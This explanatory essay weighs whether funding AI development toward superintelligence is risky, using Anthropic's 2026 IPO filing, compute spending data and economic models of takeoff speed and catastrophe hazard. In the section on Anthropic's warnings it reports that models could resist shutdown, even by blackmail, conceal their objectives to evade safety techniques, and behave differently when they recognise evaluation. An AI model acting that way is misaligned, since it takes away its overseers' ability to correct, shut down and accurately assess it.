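# Is investing heavily in AI that could lead to superintelligence itself a risky act?

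## What the question asks and how much money is involved

Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. It is still hypothetical, but several companies are developing AI that could lead to it, and they depend on investors for much of the money. People who run these companies have said that the technology could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. The question is whether investors who supply this money are themselves doing something risky.

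Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. In its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors, it warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each, as Anthropic (2026) announced on November 18. NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026) reports that they paid more than $81.3 billion in all. The sale was the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record, ahead of the $75 billion that Elon Musk's SpaceX had raised earlier in the year. Investors wanted more shares than Anthropic was selling, even though it had increased both the price and the number of shares since its first plan.

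### The buyer's risk and everyone else's

The people who bought the shares chose to take a financial risk, and they can't lose more than they paid. Anthropic's stock opened at $111.50 on its first day of trading and closed at $97.17, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation*. At the close, buyers in the offering were up 17%, while anyone who bought at the opening price was down 13%.

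A different risk falls on people who did not invest. If a Claude model helped someone release a biological weapon, or if a future model escaped its developers' control and did great damage, nearly all the victims would have no stake in Anthropic and no say in who funded it. Economists call this an externality, a harm that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the investor too, but the investor would be only one of eight billion victims, and the harm to the others does not affect whether the stock is a good buy. This second risk is the one that matters for whether funding superintelligence is a risky act.

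A prospectus covers the first risk, the one to investors. US law requires a company to disclose what could hurt their investment, so dangers to the world appear in the document as dangers to the business. Anthropic told investors, for example, that its models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures, which could lead to more "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected to this focus. He is a dean at Tufts University who, with the charity Oxfam, keeps a register of harms that AI has already done to third parties. He wants Anthropic to publish a second document on the costs to everyone else. His examples include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection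 algorithm wrongly flagged and a Kenyan worker whose job was to label toxic content. These harms are far smaller than extinction, and he does not trace them to Claude, but they are the same kind of externality.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has a legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct", according to the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26. A duty to weigh people's interests is not a duty to compensate them. Anthropic also conceded in the filing that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Victims would have to bear any losses that the company and its insurers could not pay.

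### What Anthropic warned of

Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity if developers do not build and operate it with enough safeguards and oversight. The company considered the danger greatest when people misuse or weaponise such systems, or give them a high degree of autonomy.

Among its more specific warnings, Anthropic said that models could "resist shutdown" and might even resort to blackmail to avoid being switched off. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also reports Anthropic's admission that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline as a result". Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* quotes an earlier draft, reviewed by Reuters,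 in which Anthropic said that a model may recognise that it is being evaluated and called this a "significant limitation" on the company's ability to assess safety.

Other warnings concern how Anthropic now works. Its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. A model with a hidden flaw could therefore pass the flaw on to its successors. The company also thinks progress could outrun its ability to evaluate and safeguard new models. In the full version of this process, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors.

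The risk section is unusually long, filling 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. By Chakravorti's count, it takes up 69,800 of the filing's 240,000 words. But length is weak evidence of danger. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks, and a long list helps a company defend itself if shareholders later sue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading by the blogger thezvi, found much repetition and only a brief mention of existential risk. He thinks Anthropic played the danger down. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, suspected that the industry's recent calls for caution played it up to win over investors. The concrete admissions about testing and concealment are better evidence than the page count or the mention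 of existential risk. In them, Anthropic tells investors that it cannot fully check its own product, and it is hard to see how that helps to sell it.

### Where the money comes from and where it goes

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Its largest need is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train, study and run those models. People use "investing in AI" to mean at least five ways of paying for compute, only some of which bring money to a developer.

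The largest sums come from companies that spend their own money. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) calculated that Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta together put over $210 billion into capital spending (capex), which buys long-lived assets such as buildings and chips, in the third quarter of 2026. That was 84% more than a year before. The Financial Times put the total at $207 billion, most of it for chips and data centers, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

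| Company | Spent, January to September 2026 | Planned for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $175.7 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $132 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $106 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $83.1 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $496.7 billion | $720–740 billion |

The plans come from Fitzgerald's table, and the nine-month figures come from an article on the Turkish financial site hisse.net, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. Fitzgerald's nine-month total is higher, at over $515 billion, probably because he counts more kinds of spending. The four companies' operations brought in $498 billion of cash over the same nine months, which left $1.3 billion after capital spending, compared with $144.3 billion a year earlier.

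Not all of the $720 billion or more is for superintelligence. Much of the new compute will run existing products and serve cloud customers, and Amazon's total also covers its warehouses. But the companies can also use these data centres to train frontier models.

With so little cash left over, the companies borrow. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Bondholders earn interest rather than a share of the profits, but their money pays for data centres just as shareholders' money would. The article also gives a Bank of America estimate that capital spending by the largest data-centre operators could reach $1,163 billion in 2027 and leave them about $163 billion short of cash. If that is right, they will depend more on outside money in 2027 than in 2026.

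Frontier labs without an advertising or retail business behind them have relied on outside money from the start. Anthropic raised $65 billion in venture funding in May 2026 by selling investors newly created stakes in the company, at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* puts the total raised by the end of June at $141.1 billion. Most of that was still unspent, since thezvi found $131 billion on hand. Anthropic had a net loss of $80 billion in the first half of the year. Business Today attributes the loss mainly to computing costs, which fits badly with how much money was left. On thezvi's reading, about $72 billion of the loss was an accounting effect, because certain notes Anthropic owed investors rose in value along with the company.

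Selling new shares brings money into a listed company, as venture funding does for a private one. Anthropic issued and sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares in the November offering, raising roughly $79.4 billion before fees. It raised another $26 billion in a private placement, a sale to selected investors outside the public offering, according to CNA. Together with the money from before July, this makes nearly $250 billion.

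The other 23.6 million shares already had owners, including Anthropic's seven founders, who each planned to sell about $260 million worth. None of that money went to Anthropic. Anthropic also receives nothing from ordinary purchases on the stock exchange, so the buyer who paid $111.50 on the first morning paid all of it to the seller. Such purchases can still help the company indirectly by pushing up the share price, which lets it raise more money the next time it issues shares.

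These totals overlap, so adding them up would count some money more than once. Anthropic has promised to buy nearly $900 billion of compute from partners including Amazon and Google, and a dollar invested in Anthropic can appear again in the capital spending of the company that builds its data centre.

### The acceleration argument

David Hsu, who studies technology and entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while it acknowledged that capability could outpace safety. This is the core of the case against such investment, but it leaves several steps unstated. In full, the argument has four premises:

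1. Money speeds capability. With more investment, more capable AI arrives sooner.
2. Speed adds danger. If it arrives sooner, a catastrophe becomes more likely.
3. The money would not have come from elsewhere.
4. The added danger is not outweighed by the benefits.

The first premise is less obvious than labs' spending on compute can make it look, because money pays for safety research, which makes models less likely to cause harm, as well as capability research, which makes them more powerful. Anthropic has said that about 6% of the compute for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July. If that week was typical, most of an extra dollar goes to things other than safety.

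Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, supports the second premise. He wrote in September that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". Gulf News' *Anthropic warns of 'catastrophic AI risks' ahead of $100b IPO* reproduces the passage, in which he adds that developers would have to use the time to advance alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend.

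The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills humanity within the next decade at more than 10%. If the hazard rate *h* were constant, the chance of a catastrophe within *T* years would be 1 − e^(−*hT*), and 10% over ten years would correspond to a rate of about 1.05% a year. The rate is unlikely to stay constant as the technology changes. Amodei's estimate, which Nolan gives as between 10% and 25%, has no time limit, so it cannot be converted in this way. The second premise is about how faster progress affects the hazard rate, or the total risk that builds up from it. Someone could accept Hubinger's estimate but reject the premise because they think faster progress would only bring the same danger earlier.

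Others reject numerical forecasts of extinction. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that there is little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition, and it compares extinction forecasts to past environmental alarms that its two writers consider overblown. They claim no special expertise in AI. They also accept that governments or criminals could do terrible damage with software that has no will of its own, so in their view a catastrophe is still possible, but it would be smaller.

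The third premise concerns additionality, the fraction of an investor's money that the firm would not otherwise have raised. When investors want more shares than a company is selling, as they did in November, someone else may buy the shares that one investor turns down.

The first three premises multiply together. Let *M* be the money, *a* its additionality, *s* the number of months by which each extra dollar brings dangerous AI forward, and *r* the probability of catastrophe that each of those months adds. Then

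*added risk = M × a × s × r*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that investors put in $80 billion and half of it is additional. Suppose also that every extra $100 billion brings dangerous AI forward by three months, and that each of those months adds 0.1 percentage points of risk. The additional $40 billion then brings dangerous AI forward by 1.2 months and adds 0.12 percentage points of risk, a chance of about 1 in 800. Nobody knows the true values, and treating every dollar as having the same effect is a simplification. If *a* is close to zero, so is the added risk. If money for a careful lab reduces the danger, *r* is negative and the investment makes the world safer, which is close to how Anthropic presents its own share sale.

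If the product is above zero, the investment is risky, but not necessarily wrong. An ambulance driver who speeds raises the chance of hitting a pedestrian, who never agreed to the risk and gains nothing from the journey. The speeding is still justified if the patient's need is great enough and the driver takes reasonable care. Whether investing in AI can be justified in a similar way depends on the fourth premise. Anthropic cites cures for diseases and higher productivity across the economy as benefits of the technology. But a 1 in 800 chance of killing eight billion people has the same expected death toll as the certain death of ten million, so it would take very large benefits to outweigh even a small added probability.

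## How investment turns into more capable AI

A lab spends money on compute and staff, divides them among several uses, trains a stronger model, and earns revenue that helps pay for the next one. The acceleration argument's first premise, that money speeds up capability gains, depends on how much of the money's effect remains after each of these stages.

### A dollar's path through a lab

Anthropic's accounts give the clearest view of how investment turns into more capable AI. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at most 27 cents of each dollar went to serving customers and at most 7 cents to free access to Claude. That leaves at least 66 cents for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. If safety work took 6% of research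 compute throughout those six months, as it did in a sample week in July, it received about 4 cents of each dollar.

The customers' share has fallen from as high as 44% in the first half of 2025, even though revenue grew 14-fold in a year. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also spends more on research than on serving customers. TechSpot reports that research and development cost OpenAI $19.18 billion in 2025, while delivering its products cost $7.5 billion. The research figure probably includes a lot of staff pay, so the two companies' ratios are not strictly comparable.

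Pay is the other large cost of building a model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries make up around a third of the total cost. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that its headcount had grown by about 170% in a year.

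Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks what goes into AI development, estimated that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models, according to a summary by Cunningham and colleagues. The other 90% went to experiments, in which researchers try out ideas and test designs before committing to an expensive run.

A stronger model then brings in revenue. Anthropic earned $0.40 for each dollar it spent on compute in the first quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that it now keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve customers. Its other costs slightly exceeded what was left, resulting in an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). OpenAI was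 much further from covering its costs in 2025, when it had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

So Anthropic needs investors to grow, but hardly needs them to keep running at its present size. The five largest deals in its nearly $900 billion of compute commitments would cost around $103 billion a year on average once suppliers deliver the capacity, while third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or $68 billion a year at that pace. Investors' money, or the prospect of it, lets the company order chips long before customers' payments cover the cost. Anthropic links its recent results to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, so much of the money from the November offering may not affect its models until 2028.

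### Diminishing returns

Doubling a lab's research compute does not double its rate of progress. Some of the extra experiments duplicate others, and a sensible lab tries its most promising ideas first. Economists often describe this with a power law:

*pace of progress = c × (research compute)^ε*

Here *c* is a constant and ε (epsilon), the research elasticity, measures how strongly pace responds to compute. If ε were 1, doubling the compute would double the pace. At an assumed ε of one half, pace follows the square root of compute, so a lab needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. Cutting compute also slows research less than proportionally, so a lab that loses half its research compute keeps √0.5, or 71%, of its pace.

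In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, builds a model of AI development on this rule, then adds a formula for the danger of catastrophe and a contest between labs. His inputs are assumptions that describe a scenario, not estimates of any real lab. Several come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he simply assumes that ε is one half.

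The model covers a takeoff period between two milestones. At the first, AI automates machine-learning engineering. At the second, it surpasses human scientists in every field, which is close to superintelligence. An index of capability, *F*, runs from 0 to 1 between them. A lab has compute *K*, which doubles every six months, and it devotes a share *x* to capability research. The rest goes to customers and safety research. Capability then advances at

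*pace = φ(F) × (xK)^ε*

where φ(*F*) is the productivity of research. It rises with *F* because better models help with the research, and in Gan's scenario the same compute produces progress ten times as fast at the second milestone as at the first. A lab that keeps half its compute on capability research gets through the takeoff in 18 months. It takes about 15 of them to reach the halfway point of the index and only three more to finish.

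### Why halving research costs only four months

Gan works out the arrival date for any other research share in three steps.

1. Divide both sides of the equation by φ(*F*). The right side is now (*xK*)^ε, the lab's research capacity. With ε at one half, this grows half as fast as compute and doubles once a year.
2. Add up both sides over the whole takeoff. The left side becomes a fixed total, the amount of research that lies between the two milestones, and it is the same for a fast lab and a slow one. The right side becomes (*xK*₀)^ε × (e^(γ*T*) − 1)/γ, where *K*₀ is compute at the start, *T* is the arrival date in months and γ is the growth rate of research capacity.
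3. The full-speed lab, with share *x*₀ and arrival date *T*₀, has to do the same total. Setting the two right sides equal cancels everything that the labs have in common and leaves

*e^(γT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε × (e^(γT₀) − 1)*

Suppose the lab cuts its research share from 50% to 25%. Research capacity doubles every 12 months, so e^(γ*T₀) is 2^(18/12), or 2.83. Research capacity then has to grow by a factor of 1 + √2 × (2.83 − 1) = 3.59 before the lab arrives, which takes 22.1 months.

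At 71% of the pace, the slower lab would take 22.1 months instead of 18. It would take 25.5 months if compute stayed constant, but compute keeps growing, so the lab does its remaining research with more chips. The formula depends only on the product *xK*, so a lab with half as much compute at every date would also take 22.1 months. Such a lab is always six months behind on compute, but it finishes only about four months later because both labs start from the first milestone on the same day.

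Investors affect both how much compute a lab has today and how fast compute grows. The last two rows of the table below show the results of the same equations with slower growth.

| Case | Takeoff period |
|---|---|
| 50% of compute on research, compute doubles every 6 months | 18 months |
| 25% on research, compute doubles every 6 months | 22.1 months |
| 50% on research, compute doubles every 12 months | 22.5 months |
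| 50% on research, compute stops growing at the start | 31.7 months |

The assumed elasticity matters less than the starting point. If a full-speed takeoff still takes 18 months, halving the research share would stretch it to 20.6 months with ε at 0.25 and to 23.4 months with ε at 1. Gan's lab starts with AI that can already do machine-learning engineering, so his numbers cover only the last stretch, when slower growth has little time to add up.

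### What the measurements show

Cunningham and colleagues report an Epoch AI estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold per year since 2010. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold per year. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* puts OpenAI's computing capacity, measured by the electricity it can draw, at 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 0.6 gigawatts a year later. It reached 1.9 gigawatts in 2025.

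Money also buys better methods. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute a lab needs to reach a given level of capability. If it triples in a year, the lab can match last year's model with a third of the compute. Estimates of its growth range from about threefold a year for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, to tenfold a year for the whole process. A developer in 2026 could match the pretraining performance of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, with about 1/700 of the original compute.

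Epoch AI measures capability by combining results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Across models, the score rises by about 15 points for each tenfold increase in training compute (about 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute). For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. The index shows diminishing returns in a different form from Gan's, since each further 15 points requires ten times as much compute as the last 15.

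Effective compute measures training compute and algorithmic efficiency together by multiplying them. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, compute accounts for 58% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, compute's share is about 40%. Efficiency gains also cost money, because researchers find better methods by running experiments. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that pretraining efficiency has improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. Some of the progress may therefore benefit only labs that can afford to train very large models.

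These are correlations, and compute, staff and ideas have all grown together. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) ask what would happen if compute grew more slowly. They measure capability by the time horizon, which is how long a software task takes a human when an AI agent succeeds at it 50% of the time. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the horizon depends on effective training compute and that experiments drive algorithmic progress. Under these assumptions, and given steady past growth in both compute and the horizon, the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of the horizon.

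They tested one prediction of the theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer used the same algorithms with different amounts of compute. If the theory is right, the logarithm of the horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation, and 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently the developers had used their compute. They do not treat this result as decisive, because they tested only two families and the trend showed some sign of levelling off at the top.

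One study used OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. It projected that an agent that can do month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. The data end in 2025, so the length of the delays is more informative than the dates.

Delays of years are much longer than Gan's four months because the two models make different assumptions about what drives progress. In Gan's model, progress depends on the amount of compute, so a lab 18 months from some milestone would still reach it in 31.7 months if its compute stopped growing. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, progress depends on the growth of compute, and the time horizon would eventually level off if growth stopped for good. If growth only halved, the same lab would need 22.5 months in Gan's model. By the proportional rule it would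 need 36 months, ignoring a lag of some months while the slowdown takes effect. Past data can't easily show which model is more accurate, because compute has never stopped growing.

The answer also depends on whether AI can do the research itself. Whitfill and colleagues assume there will be no "software-only singularity", in which AI systems doing research keep improving algorithms without more compute. If one began, their forecast would no longer apply.

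### Whether AI-assisted research can sustain itself

Better AI helps researchers to find better algorithms, which make better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would be strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in staff or compute. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

*return to research × research gain per ECI point × ECI points per unit of log efficiency > 1*

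They estimate the first quantity at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing roughly threefold a year. The third is the 6.5 from Epoch AI's data, assuming efficiency and training compute raise capability equally. The middle quantity must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

If researchers make their algorithms 1% more efficient, AI capability rises by 0.065 ECI points. If each point makes research 15% more productive, research effort then rises by about 1%, which produces another 1% gain in efficiency. These gains grow with each round if a point raises research productivity by more than 15%, and shrink if the increase is smaller.

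Cunningham and colleagues put the recent figure at around 9%. Anthropic's staff reported in April that Claude made them about four times as productive, whereas engineers had no clear gain in February 2025, 16 ECI points earlier. A fourfold increase spread over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, a 1% improvement in the example above would lead to a further improvement of only about 0.6%. The researchers think the fourfold figure is probably too high because it rests on people's own impressions. If so, the true value is lower still.

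But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect has been growing. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months. In September Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code, according to Financial Express. These figures measure how much the labs use AI, and may greatly overstate how much it helps. Bottlenecks could also limit the effect. AI systems doing research still need chips for their experiments, and they may soon use up the easy improvements. They might also get much better at tasks that a computer can check, such as optimising code, but stay weak at choosing what to study.

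thezvi describes "closing the loop" as Anthropic's core business plan and notes the company's claim that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't do this.

The calculation also leaves out a financial feedback loop, in which more capable models earn more revenue and attract more investment, and both pay for more compute. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower, but including it would make the threshold easier to reach. They also note that most labs' budgets depend more on investors' expectations than on current revenue. As long as research cannot sustain its own acceleration, rapid progress depends on continued funding. If the labs cross the threshold, progress could keep accelerating on the chips they already have, and investors would have less power to slow it by pulling out.

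### Where the link is weak

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, looks like a counterexample. It was more capable than GPT-4.5, yet Epoch AI thinks its final training run probably used less compute. OpenAI had found that it could get more from post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to reason and carry out tasks, and strong market pressure discouraged it from spending longer on a bigger run. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with its next flagship model.

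GPT-5 shows that the size of a model's final training run is a poor guide to what the model cost to develop. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from around $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so the experiments and training behind GPT-5 probably used more compute in total than those behind GPT-4.5. GPT-5 is evidence against the simple rule that bigger training runs make better models. It is much weaker evidence against the link between research spending and capability, because OpenAI still spent more before it produced a better model.

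The link between investment and more capable AI is weaker for the hundreds of billions that the large technology companies spend on data centres, because much of that computing power isn't used for frontier research. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* that OpenAI used only around 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Even with Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta added, the total was probably under half. If those labs split their compute between research and other uses as Anthropic does, only about a third of the world's AI compute went to frontier research. A dollar invested in a frontier lab therefore buys considerably more capability research than a dollar that Amazon spends on a data centre. The share of compute used for frontier research is likely to rise, however. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend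 $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure.

Compute for customers can also support research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI earned about $6 billion between August and December 2025 and spent about $4 billion running its models. The difference also has to cover other costs, but revenue from customers helps pay for research and makes it easier to raise the next round of funding. Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool, so it can move chips from serving Claude to training its successor.

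AI investment may be a bubble, in which case some of the money will buy little. It could push up the price of chips instead of increasing their number, or pay for data centres nobody wants to use. There are signs that compute is getting more expensive. Sacra, a research firm, reports that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72 in the third quarter, when it paid for $5 billion of more expensive short-term capacity. Idle data centres look less likely for now, since Anthropic told investors that customers want more compute than it has. If demand collapsed, the company would still owe Google, Amazon and Microsoft their minimum payments, and it could use the spare chips for research for as long as it could pay. A burst bubble would slow capability mainly by cutting off the money for the next round of building.

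Epoch AI studied Anthropic's expansion and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more frontier compute, as it summarises in *The finances of AI*. A lack of power or permission to build can also delay expansion. Local opposition in the United States led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. When chips or sites are scarce, extra investment has more effect on which lab gets them than on the total available.

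Gan's equations give a rough estimate of how much a large investment speeds up AI development when the money does turn into compute. The November offering brought Anthropic about $79.4 billion, which is 9% of its spending commitments. If the company had 9% less compute at every date in Gan's scenario, its takeoff would last about 16 days longer. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a lab that triples its compute every year would need about a month to make up the same shortfall. For each $100 billion, that is between two-thirds of a month and 1.3 months, less than half of the three months in the invented example earlier. Both estimates assume that the offering makes only a one-time difference to the amount of compute. If it also persuades other investors to keep funding growth at the present rate, its effect is larger, and the two models' estimates then differ by many months.

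## When faster progress adds danger and when it does not

The second premise of the acceleration argument is that catastrophe becomes more likely if dangerous AI arrives sooner. Whether this is true depends on where the danger comes from.

State risk builds up for as long as systems of a given capability exist. A model in use may act against its developers' intentions on any day, so the total risk grows with each day of use. Step risk comes with each advance to a new level of capability, because nobody yet knows how the stronger model will behave. It depends on how far capability rises, not on how long the rise takes. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a companion to his paper on racing labs, credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

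On these definitions, speed adds danger only because it leaves less time to learn how to make the models safe. Apart from that, a lab that moves twice as fast halves its state risk, because it spends half as long at each level. Its step risk doesn't change, because it still takes the same steps.

### Gan's hazard formula

Gan puts both risks and safety research into one formula for the hazard rate, here the chance of catastrophe per month:

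*hazard = (state term + step term × pace) × e^(−safety knowledge)*

The hazard is λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × pace] × e^(−*S*), where *F* is the capability index from his takeoff model. The state term *h*(*F*) is the monthly danger of having a model of that capability in the world, and *k*(*F*) is the danger per unit of further capability. The bracketed sum is the hazard for a lab with no safety knowledge. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which starts at zero, and every 0.69 units added to it halve the hazard.

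In Gan's scenario, a lab that devotes 5% of its compute to safety research gains 0.086 units of knowledge a month. After a year it has 12 × 0.086 = 1.03 units, which multiplies the hazard at every later capability level by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36.

Gan adds up the hazard over the whole takeoff and converts the total, *H*, into a probability of catastrophe using 1 − e^(−*H*). At full speed, *H* is 1.386, which gives a 75% chance. Suppose the labs stop capability research for a year at the start of the takeoff, continue safety research, and then resume where they left off with the same compute. The hazard after the pause falls to 0.36 × 1.386, or 0.49, and state risk during the pause adds about 0.02. The total of 0.51 gives a 40% chance.

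The 75% and 40% figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose a rate of 0.086 to reproduce them, so the fall from one to the other is not evidence that a pause would work so well. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, and guesses differ enormously. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates an initial risk of 50% that falls by about one percentage point with each year of alignment research. At Gan's rate, a year of research would cut the same 50% to about 22%.

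His companion paper shows how much depends on this number. Without safety knowledge, the hazard by the end of the takeoff is about 57 times a proposed limit of roughly 1% a month. Safety research has to halve the hazard 5.8 times to bring it under the limit. At Gan's rate, a lab that put all its compute into safety would need about 17 months to do this, or 34 months if safety research were half as productive.

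### The value of a month

The value of a month is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers cumulative hazard. In Gan's scenario, it is 0.083 at full speed. If all the labs slowed down enough to arrive a month later, cumulative hazard would fall from 1.386 to 1.303, and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 72.8%. If the chance at full speed were 25% and the rest of the scenario stayed the same, the value of a month would be 0.017, and a month's delay would lower the chance to 23.7%.

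These reductions of 2.2 and 1.3 percentage points correspond to *r* in the acceleration argument's formula. The invented example used 0.1. The reductions are so much larger here because the scenario puts a lot of danger into a short period, with three quarters of the full-speed hazard falling in the last three months.

A month of delay can also increase total risk, because it adds another month of state risk at the current level. The same month gives safety research time to reduce the hazard still ahead, by about 8% at Gan's rate. Delay lowers total risk only if this reduction is larger than the added state risk.

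Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model carries a state hazard of 1% a month and the step to its successor a hazard of 20%. A lab can take the step after six or twelve months. The table gives the cumulative hazard up to and including the step.

| | Step after 6 months | Step after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| No safety learning | 26% | 32% |
| Safety learning at 0.086 a month | 16.6% | 14.6% |

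The slower lab faces six more months of state risk, with no benefit unless there is safety learning. With safety learning, the hazard of the step itself falls from 11.9% to 7.1%, which more than offsets the added state risk. If the step were half as dangerous, waiting would slightly raise total risk even with safety learning, from 10.7% to 11.0%.

In Gan's full scenario, delay always adds risk if safety research achieves nothing. Delay is also less valuable when safety research is extremely productive, because little hazard is left to remove.

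This complicates the case for withholding money from a lab. A lab with less money may advance more slowly, but it may not use the extra time for safety, and it may cut safety research along with everything else. Gan's model does not capture the effect of such cuts because safety learning in the model depends on the share of compute used for safety, not the amount.

Gan also assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses human scientists, since the analysis counts hazard only during the takeoff. This assumption may understate how useful delay is. The danger could end then if such an AI, still under control, helped to align its successors. But if superintelligence remained dangerous after it arrived, reaching it sooner would not end people's exposure to that danger.

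### Why faster growth could be safer

*Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by the economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that faster technological progress usually lowers the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens. Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI researcher who runs an AI investment fund.

Their simplest model has only state risk. The hazard rate δ depends on the level of technology *A*, which rises without limit. To get the total risk over all time, they add up the hazard at each level, multiplied by the time the world spends there:

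*X = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (growth of A per year) dA*

The chance of long-run survival is e^(−*X*), where *X* is the total hazard added up over time. Faster growth lowers *X* because the world spends less time at each level of technology. This holds even if the next levels are more dangerous than the present one, since the world must pass through them anyway. Stagnation is the worst choice in this model because even a small constant hazard makes catastrophe certain if it lasts forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924. The hazard might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

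The result requires *X* to be finite, so the hazard must eventually fall towards zero. If it never does, a catastrophe is certain at any speed, and the chance of long-run survival is zero with or without acceleration. But acceleration can bring the catastrophe forward, which matters a great deal to the people who would have lived in between. Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models such a world, in which powerful AI runs the economy without reducing existential risk and faster growth raises the hazard rate.

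Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect the hazard to fall because richer societies spend more on safety. As people get wealthier, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. A government that weighs the two sensibly lets risk rise at first and then spends heavily to reduce it. In their illustration, the world faces a hazard of 0.1% a year and its economy grows at 2% a year. A jump ten years ahead raises the world's chance of long-run survival from about 65% to 65.7%.

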